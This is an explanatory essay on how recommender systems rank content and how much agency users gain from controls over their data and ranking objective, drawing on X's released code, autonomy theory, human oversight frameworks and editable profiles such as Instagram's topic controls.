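# User control over a recommender's data and objective

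## How a recommender works and where users can intervene

A recommender selects and ranks items for a particular person. The items can be posts, films, songs, products, jobs or other people. Recommenders began as filters for people with too much to read, and Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, counts the 1994 system GroupLens among the early ones. Today they choose much of what people see on social networks, streaming services and online shops. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, distinguish recommenders from search engines, which need a query, because recommenders often work without one.

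What a recommender shows depends on its data about the person, a learned model that makes predictions from those data, and an objective, which is a rule for what counts as a good recommendation. The company that runs the recommender usually controls all three. Some designs give users some control over the data, the objective or both, but keep the model closed. Whether this gives people meaningful agency, and whether it amounts to oversight when nobody on their side can inspect the model, depends largely on where in the process the controls sit. It therefore helps to follow one recommendation from start to finish.

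### From data to a ranked list

Large recommenders work in stages because running the most computationally demanding model on a whole catalogue would take too much computing power. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the first stage retrieves a small set of candidates from possibly billions of items, the second scores them, and the third adjusts their order for factors such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

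X, formerly Twitter, is a good example of how a recommender works because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the code released in September 2025. The post was a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark whom the viewer did not follow.

The process starts with input data, which come in three kinds. Users supply some of the data themselves, such as an age or a list of accounts to follow. The platform observes more: likes, replies, purchases, how long someone stayed on a video. The rest it infers. X's software sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities and uses them to compute how well a post matches a viewer's interests, and it gives accounts a reputation score between 0 and 100 based on who follows whom. Nobody typed any of this in, and the released code does not explain what a given community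 stands for. Advertising systems use a similar mix. The one in *LLaTTE* (2026) takes in demographics, the sequence of a person's past behaviour, their history with the ad in question, and context such as the time and the device. (The line between supplied and observed data can blur. A thumbs-down is recorded behaviour, but the user meant it as a message.)

When a viewer opens the feed, X's software retrieves about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and others from about 35 sources that search beyond those accounts. It then removes duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts that are at least 48 hours old. A post that is removed or never retrieved cannot appear in the feed, however high it would have scored.

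Next the software attaches information from other services, including the author's checkmark and the similarity between viewer and post. If the company has switched the feature on, it also attaches labels from Grok, X's language model. A ranking model then predicts how likely the viewer is to engage with the post in each of 15 ways, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. The code combines these predictions into one score. With the default values, it multiplies that score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56% of the original. Optional filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as spam, gore, adult or violent. Finally the software inserts material from about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, at fixed positions.

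The viewer's reaction to the list is added to their history, which the recommender uses for its next predictions about them. It may also become training data for the model that serves everyone. *DRanker* (2026) describes a daily job for the Disney+ homepage that samples interactions from the platform, keeps several months of history and produces hundreds of millions of training examples, with frequent retraining during the week. A model trained on such data learns largely from reactions to items that an earlier model selected. Stray and colleagues raise this as a source of bias for recommenders that plan over long sequences, but it seems to apply wherever old recommendation logs serve as training data.

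### Predictions and weights

In its simplest form, the score of an item i is a weighted sum:

s(i) = w1·p1(i) + w2·p2(i) + ...

Each p is a prediction about how this user will react to this item, and each w sets how much that reaction counts. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call the predictions "a forecasting task" and the weights "a judgment made by the platform". A prediction can turn out right or wrong, but a weight reflects what someone wants, and people can reasonably want different things.

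Suppose a recommender makes just two predictions per item: that the user will click, and that the user will judge the item worth the time. The second may sound fanciful, but platforms do make predictions of this sort. Facebook has asked people whether individual posts were worth their time, YouTube runs satisfaction surveys, and Stray and colleagues report that companies commonly train models to guess how a user would answer such a question. Take three items, A, B and C, with the scores they get under three choices of weights:

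| Item | Will click | Worth the time | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.55 |
| Order | | | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, B, A |

The first list is the exact reverse of the last, although the items, the user and the model are the same in all three cases. If the weights add up to 1, B overtakes A once the second weight passes 0.25, C overtakes A at about 0.36, and C overtakes B at two thirds. Between those points, changing the weights does not affect the order. Some orders, such as C first and A second, are impossible with any positive weights. An item that trails another on both predictions will trail it under any positive weights, so the user can choose only among the trade-offs present in the predictions.

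Real weights are harder to interpret than these because some reactions are much rarer than others. In the version of the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. But if a post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, the two add about the same amount to its score (0.025 for the like and 0.027 for the reply). The seven predicted reactions in *UniRec* (2026), which uses logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, have actual rates from 0.2% to 38.2%. Anyone who gave users the raw weights to adjust would also have to tell them how common each reaction is.

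Weights can also be negative. X's 2025 code allows a weight between −20,000 and 0 for the prediction that a viewer will report the post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms adjust weights often, and X had already updated its published figures once when that analysis appeared. The 2025 release gave no usable values, since all 30 weights default to zero in the code and the company sets the real ones elsewhere. X published its weights again in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Li and Gao report that the weight on a reply had dropped from 13.5 to 5.0 by then.

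Not every platform adds up reactions in this way. The shopping platform Shopee, in the version described in *OneRank* (2026), scores an item as

s = a·(chance of a click)·(chance of a purchase)·price + b·(chance of a click)·(advertising value) + c·relevance

The first term favours sales by value, the second favours advertising revenue, and only the third measures how well the item matches what the shopper wants. Shopee tunes a, b and c to balance the shopper's experience against its own business goals. Jannach gives a similar example from hotel booking, where a site may have reason to recommend slightly more expensive rooms because it earns a higher commission on them. So a ranking objective often includes interests besides the user's, and a company that offers users a choice of objective must decide which of its own terms to let them change.

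Some systems have no short list of weights to offer users. Several of the methods that *UniRec* compares train another model to merge the predictions, so the ranking rule is learned from data.

### What the model learns and how the list is sorted

The ranking objective and the training objective are easy to confuse because engineers call both "the objective" and both may involve weights. The training objective defines a penalty on the model's predictions, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the total penalty small. For a prediction like "will click", the standard choice is cross-entropy, which *LLaTTE* also uses. If the model gave a click the probability p, the penalty is −log p when the user clicked and −log(1 − p) when the user did not, so confident wrong predictions get the largest penalties.

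A model that makes several predictions has a penalty for errors in each, and its engineers combine these penalties in a weighted sum, as *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains. These weights determine how much each prediction's accuracy counts in training, but they do not rank items. The company has to retrain the model to change them, whereas a change to the ranking weights can take effect the next time the page loads.

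*Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) is a clear example of the second kind of change. It takes product rankings from trained models and reorders them by blending each product's predicted engagement with its carbon footprint, without changing the models. A single number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. Setting λ to 0 keeps the original ranking, and setting it to 1 puts the products with the smallest footprint first.

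The training objective still limits what the ranking objective can do. If the model wasn't trained to predict whether an item will be "worth the time", the score can't include that prediction, and a user who cares about it has no weight to increase.

The two objectives can also be one and the same, as they were in a LinkedIn recommender that Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, described while auditing it for gender bias. InstaJob notified members about newly posted jobs. For each pairing of a member with a job, it predicted the value of

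Y = α·N + R

Here N is 1 if the member applies after the notification and gets no attention from a recruiter, R is 1 if the member applies and does get attention, and each is 0 otherwise. So Y is 0 when there is no application, 1 for an application that gets a recruiter's attention, and α for one that does not. LinkedIn set α between 0 and 1 and kept the value secret. The system sent a notification when the predicted Y passed a common threshold.

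The hidden number α could matter a lot. Imagine a popular job, where a member has a 35% chance of applying and being ignored and a 5% chance of applying and being noticed, and a less popular one, where the chances are 5% and 10%. With α at 0.1, the popular job scores 0.085 and the other 0.105. With α at 0.5, the popular job scores 0.225 and the other 0.125. Job seekers may well prefer one setting to the other, because a low α favours jobs where the employer is likely to respond and a high α favours jobs that people are likely to apply for.

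Because α was part of Y, the label the model learned from, changing it would have meant retraining the model. If LinkedIn had trained separate predictions for N and R, α would have been an ordinary ranking weight that a member could in principle have set. The formula describes the version in use at the time of the audit, and newer versions may differ, according to the paper. Another LinkedIn recommender, "People You May Know", predicted how likely two members were to connect and then interact, but its exact objective is redacted in the paper.

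### Where the user comes in

A prediction is p = f(x; θ), where x is the input data and θ is the parameters the model has learned. The score then combines the predictions with the weights w. Users can intervene on x through data validation, which means checking, correcting, deleting or excluding data about themselves. They can also intervene on w, the ranking objective, through a menu, a slider or another control the platform offers. They usually have no access to θ or the rest of the model's internals.

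In the earlier example with items A, B and C, A comes first when all the weight is on clicks. If A's 0.30 rests partly on an interest the system has wrongly inferred, deleting that interest might lower the prediction to 0.15 and change the order to B, A, C. The user could also have moved B to the top by shifting some weight from clicks to "worth the time". The size of a data correction's effect is hard to predict because it depends on a function the user cannot see, and the correction may also change which candidates the system retrieves. Anyone who knew the predictions could work out the effect of changing the weights, but that change reorders only the retrieved candidates, and on a feed like X's it would leave the advertisements where they were.

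Recommenders are usually closed, but there are exceptions. When X expanded its release in August 2026, its head of product said that outsiders could run the ranker. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a tool that lets users of the social network Bluesky see inside their feed and change it.

Control is different from inspection and audit. To control a recommender is to change what it does. A "not interested" button gives users a little control but reveals nothing about the system. To inspect a recommender is to look at some part of it. X now has a settings page where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file of the labels its systems have put on their account or posts, but seeing a label does not by itself remove it. An audit is a systematic test against a stated standard, which requires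 more than inspection. Bekavac and Mayer read the code that X had published and found 13 places where they could trace no further because something was missing from the release.

In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run in the 2025 release, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, and the code alone doesn't show whether it still helps. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off, which requires access to the model. Auditors who study only the resulting feeds can show that a skew exists, but not which component causes it.

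A user with a slider is less able to check the system than either kind of auditor. Someone who puts all the weight on "worth the time" will see C at the top, but cannot tell from the list alone whether 0.55 was a sound forecast or whether the platform applied the chosen weights.

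## What makes user control meaningful

The case for letting users control their data and the ranking objective rests on a short argument:

1. A person has agency over a system to the extent that its behaviour answers to their considered choices.
2. The input data and the objective settle what a recommender shows.
3. The user sets both the data and the objective.

If all of this is true, the user has agency over the recommender.

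The argument is appealing largely because none of its premises refers to the model. If the argument succeeds, a company can keep the model closed without taking anything from its users, much as people can steer a car without understanding the engine. The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise needs qualifying, and the qualifications determine how much agency a particular control provides.

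Agency requires that recommendations answer to a user's choices, meaning that a different choice would have produced a correspondingly different list. A list can match what a user wants without meeting this requirement. Suppose a streaming service shows everyone the same ten films, and one subscriber happens to love all ten. That subscriber would have seen the same list even if they had wanted something else.

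### What the data and the objective settle

The data and the objective determine what a recommender shows only if the model stays fixed. Retraining changes the model's predictions, so it can reorder a list even when the user has changed nothing. In the earlier example, with equal weights on clicks and on "worth the time", item B scored 0.35 and item C 0.325. If retraining lowers B's predicted chance of being worth the time from 0.50 to 0.42, B's score falls to 0.31 and C moves into first place. On a service that retrains as often as Disney+, a setting could lose its original effect within days.

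The model learns mostly from other people. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) explains that social media recommenders typically predict engagement from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Training determines what counts as similar, and the result need not match any category people would recognise. A recent purchase of a novelty sweater may matter more than age or gender. A user can therefore correct every fact in their profile and still have no say over whom the recommender groups them with.

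The meaning of the objective's terms also depends on the model. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula that adds 10 times the probability of a share and subtracts 10 times the probability that the post is clickbait. A user who could double the clickbait penalty would see fewer posts that the platform's classifier flags as clickbait. If the classifier flagged every headline ending in a question mark, the main effect would be to show the user fewer of those headlines, whether or not they were clickbait.

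So the premise should be that the data and the objective determine how a given model orders a given set of candidates. The argument still works with this premise, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the user has agency over whatever the model does not determine, for as long as the model stays the same.

Users also have only partial control over the data and the objective. Platforms observe or infer much of the data, and users who can change the objective usually choose from preset options. The system in *Beyond Centralization* (2026) offers more control than most. Its users can switch at any time between a purely personalised ranking and one that mixes 60% genre-diverse content with 40% personalised items. They can also stop their device from contributing to shared learning. But the designers chose both the 60% share and genre as the kind of diversity, so someone who wants 20%,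 or films from more countries, has no setting for it.

Stray and colleagues similarly argue that designers cannot avoid consequential value judgments by letting people vote on what a recommender should prioritize, because somebody has to decide what goes to the vote.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* that only a small minority of users typically adopt the controls. Brown replies that this finding concerns the controls platforms offer now, such as "see fewer posts like this", and may not apply to more ambitious ones. Brown may be right, but this is a prediction about products that few people have used.

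Users who pick from a menu of options are still making a choice. How much agency that choice gives them depends on whether the menu includes what they would want after some thought, which is surprisingly hard to identify.

### What people want and what they want to want

Brown gives the example of someone who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it, or hated it and kept watching anyway. It may have caught their eye even though they consider such videos a waste of time, or their spouse may have started talking. The platform records the same thing in every case, and a recommender that relies only on such records will tend to show more videos like it.

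There is some evidence that people's behaviour differs from what they would choose on reflection. Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered people screen time limits that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept those limits into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People whose phone use already reflected what they wanted would have had little reason to restrict it.

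Lazar and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from considered ones. Revealed preferences show in what people pick from whatever happens to come to their attention. Considered preferences are what they would pick if they were well informed, had more to choose from and could resist their impulses. By this definition, a slider setting is not automatically a considered choice, because people can move a slider as hastily as they click on an item.

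The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin draw an older version of this distinction, between first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another clip, and second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Someone may want to watch the clip and also wish they didn't want to. Frankfurt's example is an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving did not move him. When he gives in, he does what he wants in one sense but acts against his own will in another. For Frankfurt, the central question is whether people want to be moved by the desire that moves them. Dworkin sees autonomy as the ability to examine one's desires and accept or try to change them.

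A feed could pass a test of autonomy based on matching a person's second-order desires without offering any controls. But if autonomy is a person's capacity to revise their desires, they also need some way to act on a change of mind.

*Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) applies this hierarchy to recommenders and warns that they may bypass second-order desires altogether. It suggests that engagement can be closer to voyeurism than to active wanting, so a system built on engagement may end up controlling the user. Brown makes a stronger claim, that recommenders built on behavioural signals pull people away from their second-order desires by design. Brown's claim seems right for a feed that uses only clicks and viewing time, but less clearly right for platforms that also predict survey answers, as Facebook and YouTube have done. The effect of those predictions depends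 on how much weight they get.

An advertiser or a recommender could also be the source of a person's second-order desires. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, use this problem to divide theories of autonomy into two families. According to internalist theories, including Frankfurt's, people act autonomously when they act on motives they recognise as their own. These theories have trouble explaining why someone manipulated into endorsing a motive isn't autonomous. Externalist theories can explain this because they require people to respond to reasons that others could also recognise as good. However, they need a non-arbitrary way to distinguish influences that undermine autonomy from those that are an ordinary part of life.

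Bonicalzi and colleagues do not choose between the two families, and ordinary cases rarely require a choice. Under both, a person can be influenced and still be autonomous. A recommender that introduces someone to an unfamiliar kind of music does not reduce their autonomy if they come to like it for reasons they can stand by. It becomes a problem for autonomy when it exploits weaknesses such as limited attention to serve somebody else's goals.

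It is hard to give users meaningful control just by asking them what they want, because people have limited insight into their own motives and often make up explanations afterwards. A recommender may sometimes have a more accurate picture of someone's tastes than that person does. An account of considered choice therefore cannot treat whatever a user enters in a settings page as definitive, but it can still give the user the right to change what they entered.

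### Authenticity and self-understanding

Brown's account of authenticity requires that people's first-order and second-order desires agree, and also that people understand themselves well enough to know what their second-order desires are, or to form good ones. One of his examples is a lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents and would rather paint, but has to discover that wish before she can act on it.

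Recommenders can help people understand themselves, but they can also mislead them. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. He also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and tries to change by cutting back on contact with her relatives. But the recommender picked the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, not because she had a conservative side.

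This is why Brown wants recommenders to be explainable as well as controllable. Telling Farah that "users like you" engaged with these posts would not help her. She needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her neighbourhood and how much each counted, which is information about the model. If Brown is right, a company that opens the data and the objective but keeps the model closed meets only part of what authenticity requires.

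The two requirements can also conflict. If House had chosen every playlist in advance, she might never have come across the ones that made her think. Brown suggests building discovery into the control. For example, the recommender could show people that they often engage with content popular in a certain community and let them choose whether to see more of it. This works when the pattern the model has learned matches a group that can be described, but many learned patterns don't.

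### Attention and welfare

Some authors prefer a narrower notion than autonomy that fits recommenders more closely. Lazar and colleagues define attentional agency as allocating attention deliberately and in response to reasons. They argue that opaque systems that are hard to steer make this agency harder to exercise, so people exercise it less, though they do not claim that current recommenders eliminate it. They are equally critical of feeds that show every post from followed accounts in chronological order, because these demand too much attentional agency by leaving all the sorting to the user. They propose a language-model agent that takes instructions in ordinary words. On this view, adding controls can reduce agency if using them takes more effort than people can spare.

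Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, have tried to measure attentional agency, which they define as the ability to allocate attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. They start from the value of a list to the person who sees it:

U = d1·u1 + d2·u2 + d3·u3 + ...

Each u is how much the user values the item in that position, and each d is a discount, because people pay less attention to items further down the list. "Pull" is the value a platform delivers to the user as a fraction of what it could deliver with its technology and its knowledge of that user. "Push" is the corresponding fraction for someone who wants to reach the user, such as an advertiser.

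If a user values three items at 3, 2 and 1, and the three positions have the common discounts of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, the best order gives a total of 4.76. If an advertiser pays the platform to put the least valued item first, and the other two stay in order, the total is 3.89. Pull is then 3.89/4.76, or about 82%.

The measure shows what users lose when a platform shows them a sponsored post, and platforms already compute most of what it needs. But its values come from behaviour, so it has the weaknesses of revealed preferences, as Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge. A feed that people wish they could put down but can't might score very high. Pull can also reach 100% on a platform with no controls, a problem they do not dwell on, because the formula doesn't take into account whether the user chose anything. It measures how well a platform serves a user's attention, but not whether the user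 directs that attention, which agency depends on.

People may have reason to steer a recommender even if the platform says it already gives them what they want. Recommenders are usually said to estimate people's preferences and use the estimates to find items that are good for them. This justifies a recommender by its effect on welfare and measures welfare by how well preferences are satisfied. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Most research in the field is loosely based on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. Without such an account, nobody can say whether satisfying the preferences a recommender infers makes people better off.

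Their argument weakens the platform's reply, but it also creates a problem for some defenders of user control. If satisfying an inferred preference may not benefit a person, satisfying one they entered with a slider may not either. The three-premise argument avoids this problem because it concerns agency. People may have a claim to direct their own attention even when they direct it badly. But the claim that controls will make users happier or healthier needs separate evidence.

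### Three cases

A user might have a dial that runs from "more serious" to "more fun" but isn't connected to the recommender. The user might adjust it now and then and be content with the feed. This is realistic, since placebo controls have raised satisfaction in experiments.

A user who likes their recommendations but has a dial that does nothing feels a sense of agency without having any. If their interests changed, turning the dial wouldn't change what they see, and having it gives them a reason not to look for something that works. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) makes a related point about explanations, which can increase people's awareness of an algorithm without giving them true agency over it.

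Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish descriptive autonomy, whether people in fact govern themselves, from normative autonomy, the right to be treated as a person who makes informed decisions. A company that knowingly installs a fake control violates that right even if the user would have chosen the same feed.

A dial can change the ranking and still have the wrong label. Suppose a dial is labelled "more worth my time", but turning it up moves weight towards predicted clicks. In the example with items A, B and C, a user who starts with equal weights sees B, C, A. When they turn the dial all the way up, they see A, B, C, with the item least likely to be worth their time at the top.

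The recommender has responded to the user's input but not to what they meant to choose. In one respect this is worse than the fake dial, because it takes the user further from what they wanted. Mistakes about objectives seem to be common. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites Dokoupil and Peska's finding that users' perceptions of a recommender's objectives differ substantially from what it optimises.

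Users may be able to learn what a mislabelled dial does by trying it, and then use it well, if it controls a quality they can see in a few lists of recommendations, such as length or mood. They could not do this with a dial marked "balanced news", because nobody can judge balance without knowing what was left out.

A person has a working, correctly labelled choice between a feed ranked for engagement and one ranked for predicted satisfaction. They have tried both and know that the engagement feed will keep them on the app longer. They choose it because it entertains them after work and they are happy to spend the time that way.

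Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who craves a drug and is glad of the craving. The online summary *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that if the craving faded, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back. A person who would switch the engagement feed back on after a reset has endorsed it in much the same way. They differ from someone who scrolls through an identical feed and has never thought about it, though the two might look the same in the platform's logs.

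An internalist has no reason to deny that a person's choice of an engagement-maximising feed is autonomous. An externalist would also ask whether the person could respond to a good reason to stop, such as lost sleep. The willing addict would take the drug whether or not he endorsed the craving, so his endorsement makes no difference to what he does. The choice of feed is more clearly autonomous if the person can still leave. Such a feed is therefore compatible with agency if the person understood the choice and can reverse it, though it may still be bad for them.

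### Agency without oversight

All three cases concern one person and one feed. A person can have plenty of agency over a feed without having oversight, which is the ability to detect that a system is failing and to have it corrected. A regulator could also have oversight of a recommender, with the power to inspect it thoroughly and order repairs, while its users had no settings to change.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" here means that an organisation has to give people the role, train them and support them, and someone scrolling through videos has no such role.

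*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough understanding of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A user with a working slider has some causal power over their own feed, but their epistemic access is poor because they see one list and not the predictions behind it. Some feeds also wear down users' self-control. Users' intentions may fit the role poorly too, since *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses that overseers must stay motivated and attentive, and most people open a feed to relax.

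The deeper obstacle to user control is that some failures do not show up in any single feed. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight: real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs; systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases and may lead to retraining or redesign; and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A user's controls work at most on the first layer. If a job recommender notified women about fewer well-paid jobs than it did men, each woman would still see a plausible list. Only someone who could compare many lists would find the bias, and no single user's controls could correct it for everyone.

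Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, and can create an illusion of human control. They have high-risk uses such as medicine in mind, and requiring trained overseers for every film recommender would be excessive, but the warning applies widely. A settings page could have the same effects if a company presented it as a safeguard against failures that users cannot detect.

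### A working test

The following five questions are a proposed way to judge whether a control is meaningful. They draw on several of the works above, none of which offers a single test for this.

1. **Does the choice have an effect?** The list should differ from what it would have been without the choice. Because lists also change as new items arrive, a before-and-after look is weak evidence. It is better to compare two copies of the same account at the same moment, with only the setting different.
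2. **Is it the intended effect?** A change in the list is not enough. The label, or whatever else the platform tells users, should let them predict the direction of the change and roughly what they will give up for it.
3. **Does it last?** The effect should continue until the user changes the setting, including after the model has been retrained. If the platform cannot ensure this, it should at least tell users when a setting has come to mean something else.
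4. **Can the user understand and endorse the options?** Users need to know what the options do, and the menu needs to include something they would accept on reflection. The word "can" matters. Nobody has to examine their second-order desires before choosing a film, but they should be able to reconsider and act on it.
5. **Can anyone on the user's side check?** This could be a user, a researcher, a consumer group or a regulator, as long as they do not depend on the platform's word. They need enough access to find out whether the other answers are true.

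The first four questions are about agency and the last is about oversight, but in practice agency also depends on oversight. The user with the fake dial and the user with the wrong label both believe that their controls work. Without a way to check, a user whose controls do work can't tell their situation apart from those two.

Each answer is a matter of degree, and a control can do well on some questions and badly on others. The ranking switch in *Beyond Centralization* shows people how each change of mode affects their list, which helps show whether the switch has an effect and whether that effect is the intended one. A mix of 60% and 40% is also easy to understand. But the designers' live demonstration uses mock users and lacks the full network of devices that would train the shared model, so it cannot show whether a choice keeps its effect as that model learns from other people.

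A low score also matters more for some recommenders than for others. Getting the wrong songs for an evening does little harm, but when a recommender determines which jobs people hear about, being able to check it may matter more than any number of settings.

### Does control shift the burden to users?

Control could meet all of these criteria and still not be worthwhile, because of what it requires of users. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, argues that to configure a recommender, people must first describe themselves in its terms by quantifying how much diversity, popularity or negativity they want. They must then try out settings until they find a version of themselves they are comfortable with. König compares this to a self-administered psychometric test. The process teaches people to see their own values as parameters, in an industry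 that already makes its money from measuring people.

He adds that once the controls exist, nobody can avoid choosing, because a person who keeps the default has still chosen certain trade-offs. This easily leads to the complaint that the controls let the company shift responsibility to users. If a feed makes someone miserable, the company can point to the settings page and say that the person could have changed the feed.

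The reply about responsibility is fairly strong. *Don't blame me*, a 2026 study of human oversight, notes that moral responsibility usually requires a causal link to the outcome and enough understanding of the decision.

In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. By this standard, users are responsible only for the effects they could foresee and control, which are usually a small share. They are not responsible for the default of a setting they have never heard of, or for what a hidden model does with a slider they move. The company wrote the menu, chose the default and trained the model, so it remains answerable for all three.

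The worry about self-quantification is harder to dismiss, but König partly answers it by accepting that the process can help people reach more considered preferences. In one study he discusses, people helped design a system for distributing donated food by stating, for example, that a district's poverty rate should count twice as much as travel time. Some realised that they had been applying their own rules inconsistently, and said that assigning explicit scores helped them reconcile conflicting beliefs. This is close to the reflection Frankfurt and Dworkin have in mind.

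A recommender without controls still represents people as numbers, which it derives from their clicks. König notes that a system that learns only from behaviour may become better at satisfying wants that people would rather not indulge. A slider gives people a crude way to object. Designers can reduce the burden on users by describing options in plain language and setting a default that suits people who never open the settings.

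The rest of König's objection is about how the platform uses people's answers. A person who asks for less content about dieting tells the platform something it might not have learned from their clicks, and the platform could use it to target advertisements. A binding rule that the platform may use such settings only to rank that person's feed would prevent this, which better sliders would not, as long as someone outside the company could check that the platform followed the rule.

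## Checking and correcting the data a recommender holds

Suppose a nurse uses a job site that recommends vacancies. Her profile still lists her job title as "care assistant", which is three years out of date. The site has also logged eleven clicks on adverts for warehouse work, which she opened for her brother, and from those clicks it has calculated an interest score of 0.73 for logistics. She wants to fix all three entries, but what she can do about each one depends on how the site obtained it.

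The job title is supplied data, and she can correct it easily because the site shows it in the words she typed. After she replaces it, the site has to update anything it derived from the old title (such as a pay band), retrieve new candidate vacancies and run the model on the changed input. If the site does part of this overnight, the old title still has some effect until morning. The model's learned parameters don't change.

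The clicks are observed data. If the site lists them, she can check them against her memory, but she has nothing to correct, because she did open those adverts. The mistake is treating them as evidence about her, so she needs to delete or exclude them. Excluding them keeps the record but stops the recommender from using it. The site should then recompute everything it derived from the clicks, but this isn't automatic. If it calculated the 0.73 last week and stored it separately, it can erase all eleven clicks and still keep the score.

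The score is inferred data, and it is the hardest to check. She can say that she doesn't want to work in logistics, but she can't judge whether 0.73 is right. If the number is a probability, it means roughly that 73% of people with this score click on a logistics advert when they see one, which can be true whether or not she clicks. If it measures how close two lists of numbers lie inside the model, she can't confirm or refute it from anything she knows about herself. She also doesn't know whether the site acts on scores above 0.5 or only on those above 0.9, so she can't tell whether lowering hers to 0.6 would matter. The score may also predict her clicks well while being wrong about what she wants, since she may keep clicking to help her brother.

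Some inferences are much easier to check because they correspond to something the user can know. If the site infers that she has a driving licence, she knows better than the site whether that is true. At the other extreme, many models represent each user as a vector, a list of perhaps a hundred learned numbers that have no names, so the user has little to check them against.

A correction to an inference can also be temporary. If she deletes "logistics" but the site keeps the clicks it was inferred from, the site may infer the same interest again the next time it processes her history. To make the correction last, the site has to delete those clicks too or store her objection as a rule that overrides later inferences.

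### Profiles that people can read and edit

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, calls a user model "scrutable" if the person it describes can examine it and find out why it contains what it does. *Personis* (Kay, Kummerfeld and Lauder, 2002) describes a server for such models. The server stores evidence about a person, which can include the person's own statements, and records where each piece came from. It works out a value only when an application requests one.

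With a profile of this kind, the nurse could open "interest in logistics", find the eleven clicks behind it and see what had gone wrong. She still couldn't judge the 0.73, but she wouldn't need to. But the design requires a short list of evidence and a rule that people can follow, which a model that combines thousands of signals doesn't have.

A newer approach is to write the profile in ordinary language. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) propose that a recommender should work from a short description that its user can read and edit, such as a paragraph about the films they like. It is important that the recommendations come from this text, because if a company instead had a language model summarize a hidden profile, editing the summary might have little effect on the recommendations.

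Many systems will want to use both the text and the history. Penaloza, Gouvert and colleagues (2025) do this in *TEARS*, where a language model summarises a person's tastes and the recommender blends a representation of the summary with one learned from past behaviour:

user representation = α·(summary) + (1 − α)·(history)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the text counts. Suppose, for simplicity, that scores blend in the same way. After the nurse edits her summary to rule out logistics, a warehouse job scores 0.1 on the summary but still 0.8 on her history. A hospital job scores 0.6 on both. The warehouse job's blended score is 0.8 − 0.7α, so it stays ahead of the hospital job until α passes about 0.29. At α = 0.2, she would still see the warehouse job first, even though her summary clearly rules it out. An editable profile should therefore come with some indication of how much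 the recommender relies on it.

### Meta's topic controls

Meta has brought a version of the editable profile to a very large number of people through Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature, which began on Reels, the app's short videos, in December 2025. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated), the feature reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can add topics and ask for more or less of any topic, and a change made in one part of the app applies in the others. Posts recommended because of one of these topics carry a label such as "From Running".

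Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* explains that Instagram infers the topics from recent activity. Social Media Today reports that tapping on a topic brings up examples of the videos it covers. The examples are a good idea because they show people what Instagram means by "street style", which they would have to guess from the label alone.

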